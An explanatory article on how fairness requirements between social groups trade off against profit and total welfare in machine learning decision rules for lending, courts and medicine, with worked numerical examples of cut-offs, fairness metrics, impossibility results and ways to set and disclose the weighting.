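# Trade-offs between fairness and total welfare in machine learning decision systems, and how to disclose the weighting chosen

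## Decisions, welfare and measures of fairness

Banks, courts, hospitals and aid agencies use machine learning to help decide many individual cases. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to predict how a new case will turn out. A bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court predicts whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. A decision rule then turns facts about a person into a decision, such as lend or refuse. The decision maker is the body that runs the system and whose goals the system serves, and the decision subjects are the people the decisions are about.

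The decision rule that produces the largest total benefit often spreads it unevenly across social groups, and spreading it more evenly often reduces the total. Choosing a rule therefore means weighting total benefit against even distribution, whether or not anyone writes the weighting down. Disclosing the weighting is a separate problem, because it is often a single parameter in an optimisation program, which most of the people affected have no training to read.

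### One loan application

When someone applies for a loan, a bank can use a model trained on earlier borrowers to predict the probability of repayment from data such as the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If that probability is 0.7, about 70 of every 100 applicants with similar records repay. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported in a November 2025 newsletter that euro area banks mainly use models based on decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, for credit scoring. No bank told the ECB that it used generative AI for this.

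To turn a probability such as 0.7 into a decision, the bank needs a cut-off above which it approves loans and below which it refuses them (a threshold rule). The right cut-off depends on what happens after the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models the consequences of a loan for both the bank and the borrower. In one of its simulations, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A refused applicant's score is assumed to stay the same, which is a small simplification.

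With these figures, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability $p$ of 0.8, where $p - 4(1-p) = 0$. The borrower breaks even at two thirds, where $75p - 150(1-p) = 0$. A loan to the applicant with a probability of 0.7 would therefore, on average, benefit the applicant and lose the bank money.

### Three things that go by the name "utilitarian"

Writers on this subject often contrast fairness with a "utilitarian" objective, a term they use for at least three different things. One is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Another is the decision maker's own benefit, such as a bank's profit. The third is total welfare, the sum of benefits minus harms over everyone counted, including decision subjects. Of these, only total welfare is utilitarian in the philosophical sense.

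The three diverge in a small invented example. A bank has 400 applicants, 100 at each of four repayment probabilities: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. It earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default, and borrowers' scores change as in the simulation above. An approval counts as correct if the applicant repays, and a refusal if the applicant would have defaulted. In the last column, each point is valued at 10 dollars so that the borrowers' points can be added to the bank's money.

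| Approve at or above | Loans | Correct decisions | Bank's profit (dollars) | Borrowers' score points | Total welfare (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 60% | 5,000 | +5,250 | 57,500 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 70% | 0 | +6,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 75% | −10,000 | +4,500 | 35,000 |

Each objective leads to a different cut-off. The loosest is the most accurate, because approving anyone who is more likely than not to repay is usually correct. The strictest is the most profitable. The middle one gives the highest total welfare, but only because a point is valued at 10 dollars. If a point is worth less than about 6.67 dollars, the strictest cut-off also gives the highest total welfare. Measuring total welfare therefore requires a weighting between the bank and its customers, even before considering fairness between groups.

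Public bodies face the same ambiguity. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies pretrial detention. Its objective, called immediate utility, is the expected number of violent crimes prevented minus a constant $c$ times the number of people detained. The defendants' interests count only through $c$, which is the same for every defendant, and long-term effects are left out. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives the decision maker and the decision subjects separate utilities, and adds a social planner, such as a regulator, who judges how the subjects' benefits are distributed across groups. In this framework, accuracy is the special case in which the decision maker gains equally from either kind of correct decision and nothing from either kind of error, which poorly describes a bank that loses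 four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan.

Accuracy can improve because people are doing worse. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model applicants who reapply after the first decision has changed their scores. An applicant whose score has fallen far after a default is easier to classify than a borderline one, so a lender that measures its losses by accuracy can gain from the default. A lender that counts only the gains and losses on loans it makes does not get this benefit.

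### Accuracy already assumes a set of weights

The most general version of this point comes from Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. Welfare economists score an outcome with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's benefits into one number. Rosenfeld and Xu use a weighted average:

$$\text{welfare} = \mathbb{E}[\,w(x)\,u(x,y)\,]$$

Here $u(x,y)$ is the benefit to a person with features $x$ and true outcome $y$, and $w(x)$ is the welfare weight on that person. If $u$ is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and $w$ is 1 for everybody, the formula becomes average accuracy. A designer who maximises accuracy therefore adopts a welfare function in which a correct prediction benefits everyone equally and everyone has the same weight.

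Both assumptions are open to doubt. Gupta and colleagues note that a wrongful refusal may do more harm to applicants who have few alternatives. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students extra tuition will help to pass an exit exam. Choosing students this way maximises the number who pass, but ignores who gets the help and how much passing would matter to them.

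Their paper also argues that welfare should be a core criterion for designing learning algorithms, alongside established criteria such as generalisation to new data. They concede that this requires measuring benefits and comparing them between people, which economists have long disputed, and that someone must act as the planner. These difficulties count against the recommendation but not against the observation about accuracy, which follows from algebra alone. A designer who avoids welfare functions because the weights are subjective still ends up using equal weights.

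### Four measures of fairness between groups

A group fairness metric is a number comparing how a decision rule treats two or more social groups. To illustrate the common ones, we divide the 400 applicants into two groups of 200. Group A has 70 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.9, 70 at 0.7, 40 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.2. Group B has 30, 30, 60 and 80 applicants at the same probabilities. In group A, 140 people would repay, compared with 100 in group B, so the base rates (the share of each group with the good outcome) are 70% and 50%.

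In the formulas, $D=1$ means that the bank approves, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, $S$ is the predicted probability and $G$ the group.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

The bank approves the same share of each group, whatever their prospects of repaying.

Equal opportunity requires equal rates of favourable decisions among the qualified:

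$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group.

Equal false positive rates put the same condition on people who would not repay:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

In lending, a false positive is a loan that ends in default. In court, "positive" usually means high risk, so a false positive is someone treated as dangerous who would not have reoffended, and the complaint comes from the group with the higher false positive rate.

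Calibration concerns the score instead of the decision. For every score $s$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B)$$

A score of 0.7 means the same chance of repayment whichever group the applicant belongs to.

The invented scores are calibrated by construction. With the cut-off at 0.65, the other measures come out as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 70% | 30% |
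| Approved, of those who would repay | 80% | 48% |
| Approved, of those who would default | 47% | 12% |
| Repaying, of those approved | 80% | 80% |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A bank can satisfy parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment when repayment rates differ between groups. Parity may also harm borrowers. In their simulation, which used American credit scores from 2003 and the four-to-one loss ratio, Liu and colleagues found that a profit-maximising bank under demographic parity lent to so many Black applicants that the group's average score fell. The average did not fall under equal opportunity, and with a ten-to-one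 ratio it did not fall under either requirement, so the result depends on the assumed loss ratio.

Equal opportunity has its own practical weakness. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the second and third rows of the table.

Gaps of this kind also occur at real lenders. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, examined 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Under a simple statistical model that did not use sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, the approval rate of a marginalised subgroup was still 0.67 times that of the comparison group, and its equal-opportunity gap was 16.5 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues explain that leaving out sensitive attributes does not help much because other features in the data predict them. A neural network separated good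 from bad risks better than the simple model, but the approval ratio fell to 0.58.

### When the measures cannot hold together

When base rates differ, a rule that satisfies some of these measures will usually violate another. Perfect predictions would satisfy equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and calibration, but they would violate demographic parity because the bank would approve each group at its own base rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that risk scores face a conflict even without demographic parity. They considered three conditions: scores match actual frequencies in each group, the average score among people with the good outcome is equal across groups, and so is the average among people with the bad one. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and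 they can nearly hold only if one of those exceptions is nearly met.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no classifications, by way of an identity that makes the reason visible. In lending terms, with $b$ for a group's base rate and PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{approval rate among repayers}$$

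In the example, PPV is 80% in both groups, a condition called predictive parity. If the bank also equalised approval rates among repayers (equal opportunity), the first fraction would still be 7/3 for group A and 1 for group B, so group A's false positive rate would be 7/3 times group B's. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows algebraically that equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible when base rates differ, but that the false positive rates must then differ in this way.

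Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The tool's maker answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were numerically correct. Because the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, any cut-off with predictive parity had to produce some imbalance in the errors, but this does not establish which measure a court should prioritise.

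### Fairness among individuals

All four measures compare groups, but a rule can treat two groups alike while treating the people within them very unevenly. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure unfairness as inequality of benefits between individuals. A person gets 1 for a correct decision, 0 for an undeserved refusal and 2 for an undeserved approval. They then apply an index that economists use for income inequality. One version, half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their mean, is exactly the sum of a part between groups and a part within them.

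For the 0.65 cut-off the index is 0.179, and the difference between the groups accounts for only about 3% of that. Suppose the bank now closes the gap in average benefit by approving 40 more people from group B. Choosing people with a probability of 0.2 raises the total index slightly, to 0.180, while choosing people with a probability of 0.6 lowers it to 0.140. Both choices give the same group averages and remove the between-group part of the index. Speicher and colleagues also found in experiments that methods that removed inequality between groups could raise it within them, and sometimes overall.

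They acknowledge that the benefit values are contestable. Theirs treat a loan that ends in default as the best outcome for an applicant, while in the model of Liu and colleagues it is the worst. A different difficulty, shown in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), is that always preferring the classifier that does better on a parity measure conflicts with the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if it helps someone and hurts nobody.

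### The design problem

The bank has to decide whether to design its rule for profit alone or for the borrowers' outcomes as well, and which gap between groups, if any, to narrow. It also has to decide how much of one quantity to give up for another. The 10 dollars per credit-score point was one weight for such a trade-off, and a limit on the gap between 80% and 48% would imply another. A further question is whether the regulator or the applicants get to see these figures, or only the team that built the model.

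## Why a fairness requirement changes the best decision rule

A bank that cares only about profit doesn't need to know an applicant's group once it knows their probability of repaying. If the bank must also equalise approval rates or error rates between groups, the most profitable rule usually sets a different cut-off on that probability for each group.

### One cut-off for everyone

Suppose a bank gains $g$ on a repaid loan and loses $\ell$ on a default. A loan to someone with repayment probability $p$ earns, on average,

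$$gp - \ell(1-p) = (g+\ell)\left(p - \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}\right)$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $\ell/(g+\ell)$. Total profit is the sum of these amounts over everyone who gets a loan, so the bank does best by lending to everyone above that cut-off and nobody below it. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the cut-off is 0.8. If gains and losses are the same for everyone, the cut-off does not depend on group membership.

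For courts deciding whom to detain, Corbett-Davies and colleagues define immediate utility as the sum of $p - c$ over the detainees, where $p$ is the probability of a violent crime and $c$ is the cost of one detention. To maximize this utility, a court should detain anyone whose risk exceeds $c$. They point out that this rule is also fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

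One standard can still produce very unequal results. Take a smaller invented set of applicants than before, with only two repayment probabilities.

| | Applicants at 0.9 | Applicants at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 |

If the bank gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when it isn't, a loan to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying earns 0.5 on average, and a loan to someone with a 0.7 chance loses 0.5. The bank therefore lends only to the 70 people with a 0.9 chance, for an expected profit of 35. It approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

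This conflict can arise even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group had a repayment probability of 0.7, while half of another group had 0.9 and half had 0.5. Both groups would repay 70% of the time, but the bank would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations of equal average risk. The conflict therefore occurs in cases that the impossibility results of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova do not cover, since those results require unequal base rates.

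A single cut-off can also treat groups unequally if their scores are produced differently. In an example from the same paper, 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. For Black defendants, the court uses prior arrests to separate people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, it ignores prior arrests and gives everyone a score of 20%. The court therefore detains some Black defendants but no white defendants, even though the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for all.

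### Why equal rates call for separate cut-offs

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the rule with the highest immediate utility under demographic parity applies a separate cut-off to each group. The best rule under equal false positive rates also does this, though with different cut-offs. For example, a court might have to detain white defendants whose risk is above 0.1 but Black defendants only if their risk is above 0.2.

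Suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity by approving 30% of each group. It earns most by approving the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay. Each group's cut-off is the lowest repayment probability among those approved, and it will generally differ between the two groups.

The bank must also choose the common approval rate. If the groups are the same size, raising the rate slightly brings in one more borrower from each, so the bank stops raising it when the profit on one just covers the loss on the other. At that point the two cut-offs average 0.8, and the bank is lending at a loss to some people in one group while refusing profitable borrowers in the other.

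Under a requirement of equal false positive rates, the rate set for each group fixes the number of defaults the bank can expect from its loans to that group. Suppose the bank lends to someone with a 0.7 probability of repaying while refusing people at 0.9 in the same group. A loan at 0.7 adds 0.3 of a default on average, and a loan at 0.9 adds 0.1. The bank can replace one loan at 0.7 with three at 0.9 without changing the group's false positive rate, and on average two more loans are repaid. Any rule that passes over better risks for worse ones can be improved by a similar swap, so the best rule must be a cut-off within each group. A single cut-off for both groups would meet the requirement only if it happened to give them the same false positive rate.

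The theorem also covers cases where the number of favourable decisions is fixed in advance, and looser requirements such as a limit on the gap in false positive rates. It assumes that probabilities are spread smoothly, so when many applicants share a score, as in the invented example, the bank may have to draw lots among them.

### Equal approval rates, two ways

The bank can reach demographic parity by lending to 30 more people in group B, each with a 0.7 probability of repaying, which raises that group's approval rate to 50%, the same as group A's. It can also do so by refusing 30 good applicants in group A, which lowers that group's rate to 20%, the same as group B's. Either change reduces profit by 15, to 20. Any common rate between 20% and 50% gives the same profit.

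Unlike the bank, borrowers would be better off overall if it met the parity condition by lending more in group B rather than refusing more in group A. Suppose each borrower gains 1 by repaying and loses 1 by defaulting, a milder penalty than in the earlier simulation. Their combined welfare is 56 under the single cut-off, and it rises to 68 if the bank lends more in group B but falls to 32 if it refuses more in group A. If a unit of welfare counts the same for borrowers as for the bank, the total goes from 91 to 88 in the first case and to 52 in the second. Both options satisfy the parity condition, but the second reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Moral philosophers call this levelling down, and a standard objection to strict equality is that it permits it.

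The exact tie comes from the round numbers. If the weaker applicants in group B repaid with probability 0.71, a profit-maximising bank would lend to 30 more of them. At 0.69, it would instead turn away 30 good applicants in group A. The bank's choice therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in a prediction, which is well within the error of most credit models.

Other fairness metrics break the tie in ways that are hard to guess from their definitions. The table gives the most profitable rule under each metric. The loan figures for equal opportunity are averages because the rule uses a lottery.

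| Requirement | Loans in A | Loans in B | Bank's profit | Borrowers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 35 | 56 |
| Demographic parity, lending more in B | 50 | 50 | 20 | 68 |
| Demographic parity, refusing more in A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Equal false positive rates | 50 | 35 | 27.5 | 62 |
| Equal opportunity | 21.6 | 20 | 20.8 | 33.3 |

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an improvement on parity, leads this bank to turn away more than half of the good applicants in group A. An extra loan in B and a refusal in A each cost the bank 0.5, but the refusal removes 0.9 of a repaying borrower from A's count, while the loan adds only 0.7 to B's. Refusing therefore closes more of the gap for the same loss. Under a requirement on false positives, the loan would close more of the gap, because it adds 0.3 of a defaulter to B's count while the refusal removes only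 0.1 from A's. These results don't rank the metrics in general, since other numbers would give other results, so a designer has to work out whether a requirement will favor extra loans or refusals before adopting it.

### Cut-offs that favour the less promising

The 2017 theorem covers a few metrics, and *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends it to a much wider class. Wilms and Heitz let a decision have any value to the person it concerns, depending on how that person's case would turn out, and average these values within each group. The score can measure unfairness as the gap between these averages, or it can reflect another principle, such as the benefit to the worst-off group.

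The Pareto frontier is the set of rules for which neither the decision maker's benefit nor the fairness score can improve without the other getting worse. Every rule on it consists of one cut-off per group, applied to the predicted probability. This holds for partial fairness as well as full equality. The proof again uses swaps. If a group's rule is not a cut-off, the designer can change two decisions at once so that the decision maker gains and the group's average benefit stays the same.

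Under a fairness requirement, the best rule sometimes gives favourable decisions to people below a cut-off instead of above it. This can happen when a favourable decision helps some people and harms others. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves patients who have a disease but has severe side effects for those who do not. In their simulation, a patient gains 1 from correct treatment and loses 1 from mistaken treatment, while the decision maker gains 1 and loses 0.5. Without a fairness requirement, the decision maker treats everyone whose probability of disease is above one third. When the gap in average benefit between the groups must be below 0.18, the best rule treats the patients more likely to have the disease in one group and those less likely to have it in the other.

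This happens because the rule has to hold down the better-off group's average benefit with the least loss to the decision maker. Leaving a patient with a probability of 0.9 untreated loses the decision maker 0.85 and takes 0.8 from the patient. At 0.6, the decision maker loses 0.4 and the patient loses 0.2. The decision maker therefore loses less per unit of benefit removed by leaving the surest cases untreated. No hospital should do this, and the result is best read as a warning about a score that measures only the gap between group averages. If the score were the benefit to the worst-off group, withholding treatment from the other group would not improve it.

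Lending has the same structure, since a loan helps those who repay and harms those who default. In the invented example, nobody is risky enough for an upper cut-off, but equalising borrowers' average gain still pushes the bank towards refusals. The bank would have to either lend to 60 more people in group B, for a loss of 30, or refuse 30 people in group A, for a loss of 15.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises an earlier example of upper cut-offs, from a 2022 result by Baumann and colleagues on predictive parity (equal success rates among those approved). Separate lower cut-offs for each group are usually best, but in some cases the best rule sets an upper cut-off for one group and selects its least promising members. If the requirement also covers the people refused, the best rules are more complicated and treat people unevenly within every group but one.

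### Why the method of building the system does not matter

Engineers have three broad ways to make a system fairer: altering the training data, adding a fairness term to the training objective, or adjusting the decisions of a finished model. Even a clever method may not avoid separate cut-offs.

Wilms and Heitz show why no system can achieve a better trade-off between fairness and the decision maker's benefit than group-specific cut-offs can. Any system gives favourable decisions to some share of the people at each probability in each group. Those shares determine the average benefit to the decision maker and to each group, so two systems with the same shares are equivalent for this purpose. The frontier, which is the set of best achievable trade-offs, depends only on how probabilities are distributed in each group, what the decisions are worth to each side, and which fairness score the designer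 uses. A method that gets close to the frontier must therefore get close to group-specific cut-offs, even if its designers didn't intend to use them.

Wilms and Heitz tested this on US census data, predicting whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They ran a published algorithm that searches for good compromises between accuracy and equal approval rates. The algorithm is not given the protected attribute (the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race). At the most accurate setting, it used a cut-off of roughly 0.5 for both groups. At a setting where approval rates differed by 5 percentage points, it had in effect lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, though the cut-offs were not sharp. It could do this because it had inferred enough about group membership from the other features. Wilms and Heitz call this observation anecdotal, and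 it comes from one algorithm on one dataset, but the theorem gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere.

The theorem deals with one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover a requirement to equalise both false positives and false negatives. It also assumes that decisions have the same value for everyone in a group who has the same outcome.

### Where the law restricts use of the group

Separate cut-offs are often illegal. US credit law, for example, prohibits lending decisions that depend explicitly on race or gender (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithm Design*). One response is to use the protected attribute during training, so that the model learns to produce similar approval rates across groups, but to withhold it when the model makes decisions.

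*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that it is self-defeating to train a model for equal outcomes across groups while withholding the group attribute when it makes decisions. When other features correlate with the group, the model uses them to treat the groups differently, and it also discriminates within groups. In general, it gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes than a model that uses the attribute openly.

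In the lending example, suppose the bank cannot see group membership but knows where applicants live. At each repayment probability, 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the north. To equalise approval rates by lending more, the bank has to approve about 41 of the 74 northern applicants with a repayment probability of 0.7. Five or six of them belong to group A, which widens the gap again, so the change costs 20.6 instead of 15. The 16 members of group B in the south with the same probability get no loans. Equalising the rates by refusing more applicants in the south would cost 18.3, also more than before.

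Wilms and Heitz point out that if group-specific cut-offs legally count as discrimination, it is unclear whether a model that reproduces them without data on group membership should count too. This makes it hard to apply the distinction between direct discrimination (treating people differently because of their group) and indirect discrimination (a neutral rule with unequal effects). Courts can still use the frontier to check whether a decision maker could have met its goals with less inequality.

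American lenders face this problem now. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from its regulations. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which are for groups with particular credit needs. It took effect on 21 July (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

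Some states are moving the other way. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the lenders' complaint that the state's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Mathematically, the complaint has some force where a lender already uses the best predictions available and the remaining gap comes from different distributions of risk. It is much weaker where the lender's model is far from the frontier, because the lender can then reduce the gap without losing profit.

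### When the conflict is mild or absent

The cost of equal approval rates depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off. In the lending example none are, so every changed decision costs the bank 0.5. If 30 of group B's weaker applicants had a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.7, lending to them would cost 0.05 each, or 1.5 in all, and profit would fall only from 35 to 33.5. Where probabilities are spread smoothly, the first small adjustments to the cut-offs cost almost nothing, and the cost grows faster as the cut-offs move apart.

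Some fairness requirements don't reduce total welfare because the single cut-off already meets them. In the example, 90% of approved borrowers repay in both groups, so predictive parity holds. The cut-off would also meet demographic parity if the same share of each group lay above 0.8, even if the groups differed in other ways.

Liang and colleagues classify the inputs a system uses by how they affect each group's error. They define accuracy as low error for each group and unfairness as the gap between the two groups' errors. They then compare the algorithm that is best for one group with the algorithm that is best for the other. If each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm, the inputs are "group-balanced". If the same group has the lower error under both algorithms, the inputs are "group-skewed" towards that group.

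With balanced inputs, the only trade-off is between one group's accuracy and the other's. The two groups' errors become equal at some point between the best algorithm for one group and the best for the other, so there is no reason to make predictions worse for both, however much the designer cares about the gap. With skewed inputs, the errors may never become equal between those two algorithms, and beyond a certain point the gap narrows only if both errors rise. A designer who cares enough about the gap may then accept worse predictions for everyone.

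Skew arises when the data are more informative about one group than the other, for instance because hospitals keep more accurate records of high-income patients. Balance can arise when the same features mean different things in the two groups but predict the outcome equally well in each. If group membership is unrelated to both the features and the outcome, there is no trade-off.

Liang and colleagues found a clear conflict between fairness and accuracy in one health dataset and almost none in another. The first dataset covers 48,784 hospital patients, and the task is to predict who will have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The algorithm that was best for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them and 1.9% of white patients. The one that was best for white patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. The inputs are skewed towards white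 patients, and narrowing the gap in error rates mostly means making predictions worse for both groups. Some of the gap reflects how common severe illness is in each group, since predicting that nobody is so ill would misclassify 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients. In the second dataset, 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, predictions were poor for both men and women, with error rates of about 39% under either group's best algorithm.

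These results concern equal errors and do not carry over directly to equal approval rates, which even a perfect predictor can violate.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy bears on whether regulators should ban an input. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator that controls what information a system may use while someone else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the algorithm. In one of their examples, a test predicts perfectly for one group and is right 60% of the time for the other. Without the test, the algorithm is wrong half the time for both groups. With it, the error rates are 0% and 40%. A regulator that cared only about the gap between these rates would ban the test, even though the ban would leave both groups worse off. If the system could use group membership, the regulator could instead add noise to the first group's test results until both groups had an error rate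 of 40%, which is better for both groups than the ban.

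## Constraints, penalty weights and the frontier of possible compromises

A bank that accepts separate cut-offs for two groups still has to decide how far apart to set them. Designers settle this by capping the unfairness, penalizing it by a chosen weight, or working out how much total welfare would be lost at each level of unfairness and then choosing a level.

### Three ways to write the compromise

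Let $B(\pi)$ be the benefit from a decision rule $\pi$, such as expected profit, and $U(\pi)$ its unfairness, such as the gap in approval rates. A fairness constraint is a limit $\kappa$ on unfairness that the rule may not exceed, whatever the cost:

$$\max_\pi B(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\pi) \le \kappa$$

A penalty weight $\lambda$ is the amount of the main objective the designer will give up to remove one unit of unfairness:

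$$\max_\pi \; B(\pi) - \lambda\, U(\pi)$$

A designer who wants to see the options first can solve the capped problem for every value of $\kappa$. The solutions trace out the Pareto frontier, and someone then picks a point on it.

A small change to the lending example illustrates all three. As before, each group has 100 members, and without a fairness requirement the bank lends to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, for a profit of 35. Suppose that 10 of group B's weaker applicants have a repayment probability of 0.79, another 10 have 0.76, and the rest still have 0.7. The bank loses an average of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 per loan to these three sets of applicants, respectively. Each extra loan narrows the gap by one percentage point, and the bank makes the loans that lose the least first.

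| Gap in approval rates (points) | Extra loans in group B | Bank's profit | Cost of closing the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 35.0 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 34.5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 20 | 32.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 30 | 27.5 | – |

A cap of 10 points leads the bank to the third row. So does a penalty weight of 0.3 per point, because the first 20 loans cost less than 0.3 each and the next would cost more. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 has the same effect. A bank that could see the whole table could choose the third row directly.

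### The price inside a cap

Every cap has a shadow price, the benefit the decision maker would gain if the cap were one unit looser. Under a cap of 15 points, the bank makes 15 extra loans, the last five to applicants at 0.76. Raising the cap to 16 would let the bank make one fewer of those loans, so the shadow price is 0.20 per point. The shadow price acts as a $\lambda$, even if nobody at the bank has written one down.

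The best rule under a penalty on unfairness is always also the best rule under a cap set at that rule's own level of unfairness. If another rule met the cap and produced more total welfare, it would also score higher under the penalty, so the original rule could not have been the best.

A penalty can replace a cap on unfairness only if the frontier bows outwards, meaning that each further unit of unfairness removed reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before. The frontier in the table has this shape. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Blumenstock and colleagues (2020) proved an equivalence of this kind for rules that trade a private objective such as profit against a public one such as social welfare. The best rules for the combined objective correspond to a broad class of profit-maximising rules under fairness constraints.

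Even then, a weight may not determine a single gap. With $\lambda$ at 0.20, the bank is indifferent between every gap from 10 to 20 points, so it could choose 15 but has no reason to prefer it. In the original example, where all the weaker applicants were at 0.7, closing the gap costs 0.50 per point throughout, and the frontier is a straight line. The gap then stays as it is if the weight is below 0.5 and closes completely if the weight is above 0.5, so a bank that wanted to stop at 10 points would need a cap.

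A dented frontier is worse. Suppose the bank has to buy one of three finished models, with these results:

| Model | Gap (points) | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 35 |
| Y | 15 | 25 |
| Z | 0 | 20 |

Model Y is on the frontier because neither of the other models beats it on both measures. A cap of 15 selects Y, but no penalty weight does, because Y scores higher than Z only if $\lambda$ is below one third and higher than X only if $\lambda$ is above two thirds.

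Choosing between rules at random can fill in the dent in the frontier. If the bank tossed a coin for each applicant to decide whether to apply X or Z, its expected profit would be 27.5 and the expected gap 15 points, which is better than Y. In general, tossing a coin between two rules averages their benefits, and the resulting gap is at most the average of their gaps. However, a bank might not be permitted to decide loan applications this way.

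Caps and penalties also have different effects when the applicants change. Suppose the bank adopts the rule in the third row, and the following year all of group B's weaker applicants are at 0.7. Under a cap of 10 points, the gap stays at 10 but the cost rises from 2.5 to 10. Under a weight of 0.3, the bank stops making the extra loans and the gap goes back to 30. A cap limits the gap whatever the cost, whereas a penalty limits how much the bank will give up for each point by which the gap shrinks. A regulator that has promised the public a particular gap should therefore set a cap, and a charity with a fixed budget may prefer a penalty.

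### Data, training or cut-offs

The three ways of building a fairer system differ in how easily a team can reach a chosen compromise. Changing the training data, for example by giving some records more weight, works with any model. But the team learns the resulting gap and the loss in total welfare only after training, so meeting a particular cap on the gap takes trial and error.

At the other end, a team can leave the model unchanged and move only the cut-offs. The frontier is easiest to draw this way, because trying new cut-offs requires no retraining. For each of their datasets, Gupta and colleagues fixed the predicted probabilities and tried 100 cut-offs per group.

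During training, the usual method is to minimise error plus $\lambda$ times unfairness. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all training-time methods take this form and therefore cannot reach the dented parts of a frontier. They propose minimising the larger of two weighted shortfalls instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max\{(1-\lambda)\,\tilde R(\theta),\; \lambda\,\tilde U(\theta)\}$$

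Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\tilde R$ and $\tilde U$ are error and unfairness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This formula, known as Chebyshev scalarisation, can reach every point on the frontier, and it would find model Y above. Y's rescaled lost profit is two thirds and its rescaled unfairness is one half, so with weights of one half each, its larger weighted shortfall is one third, compared with one half for X and for Z. The formula can also return a rule when another rule does equally well on one goal and better on the other, so Wei and Niethammer discard such rules at the end.

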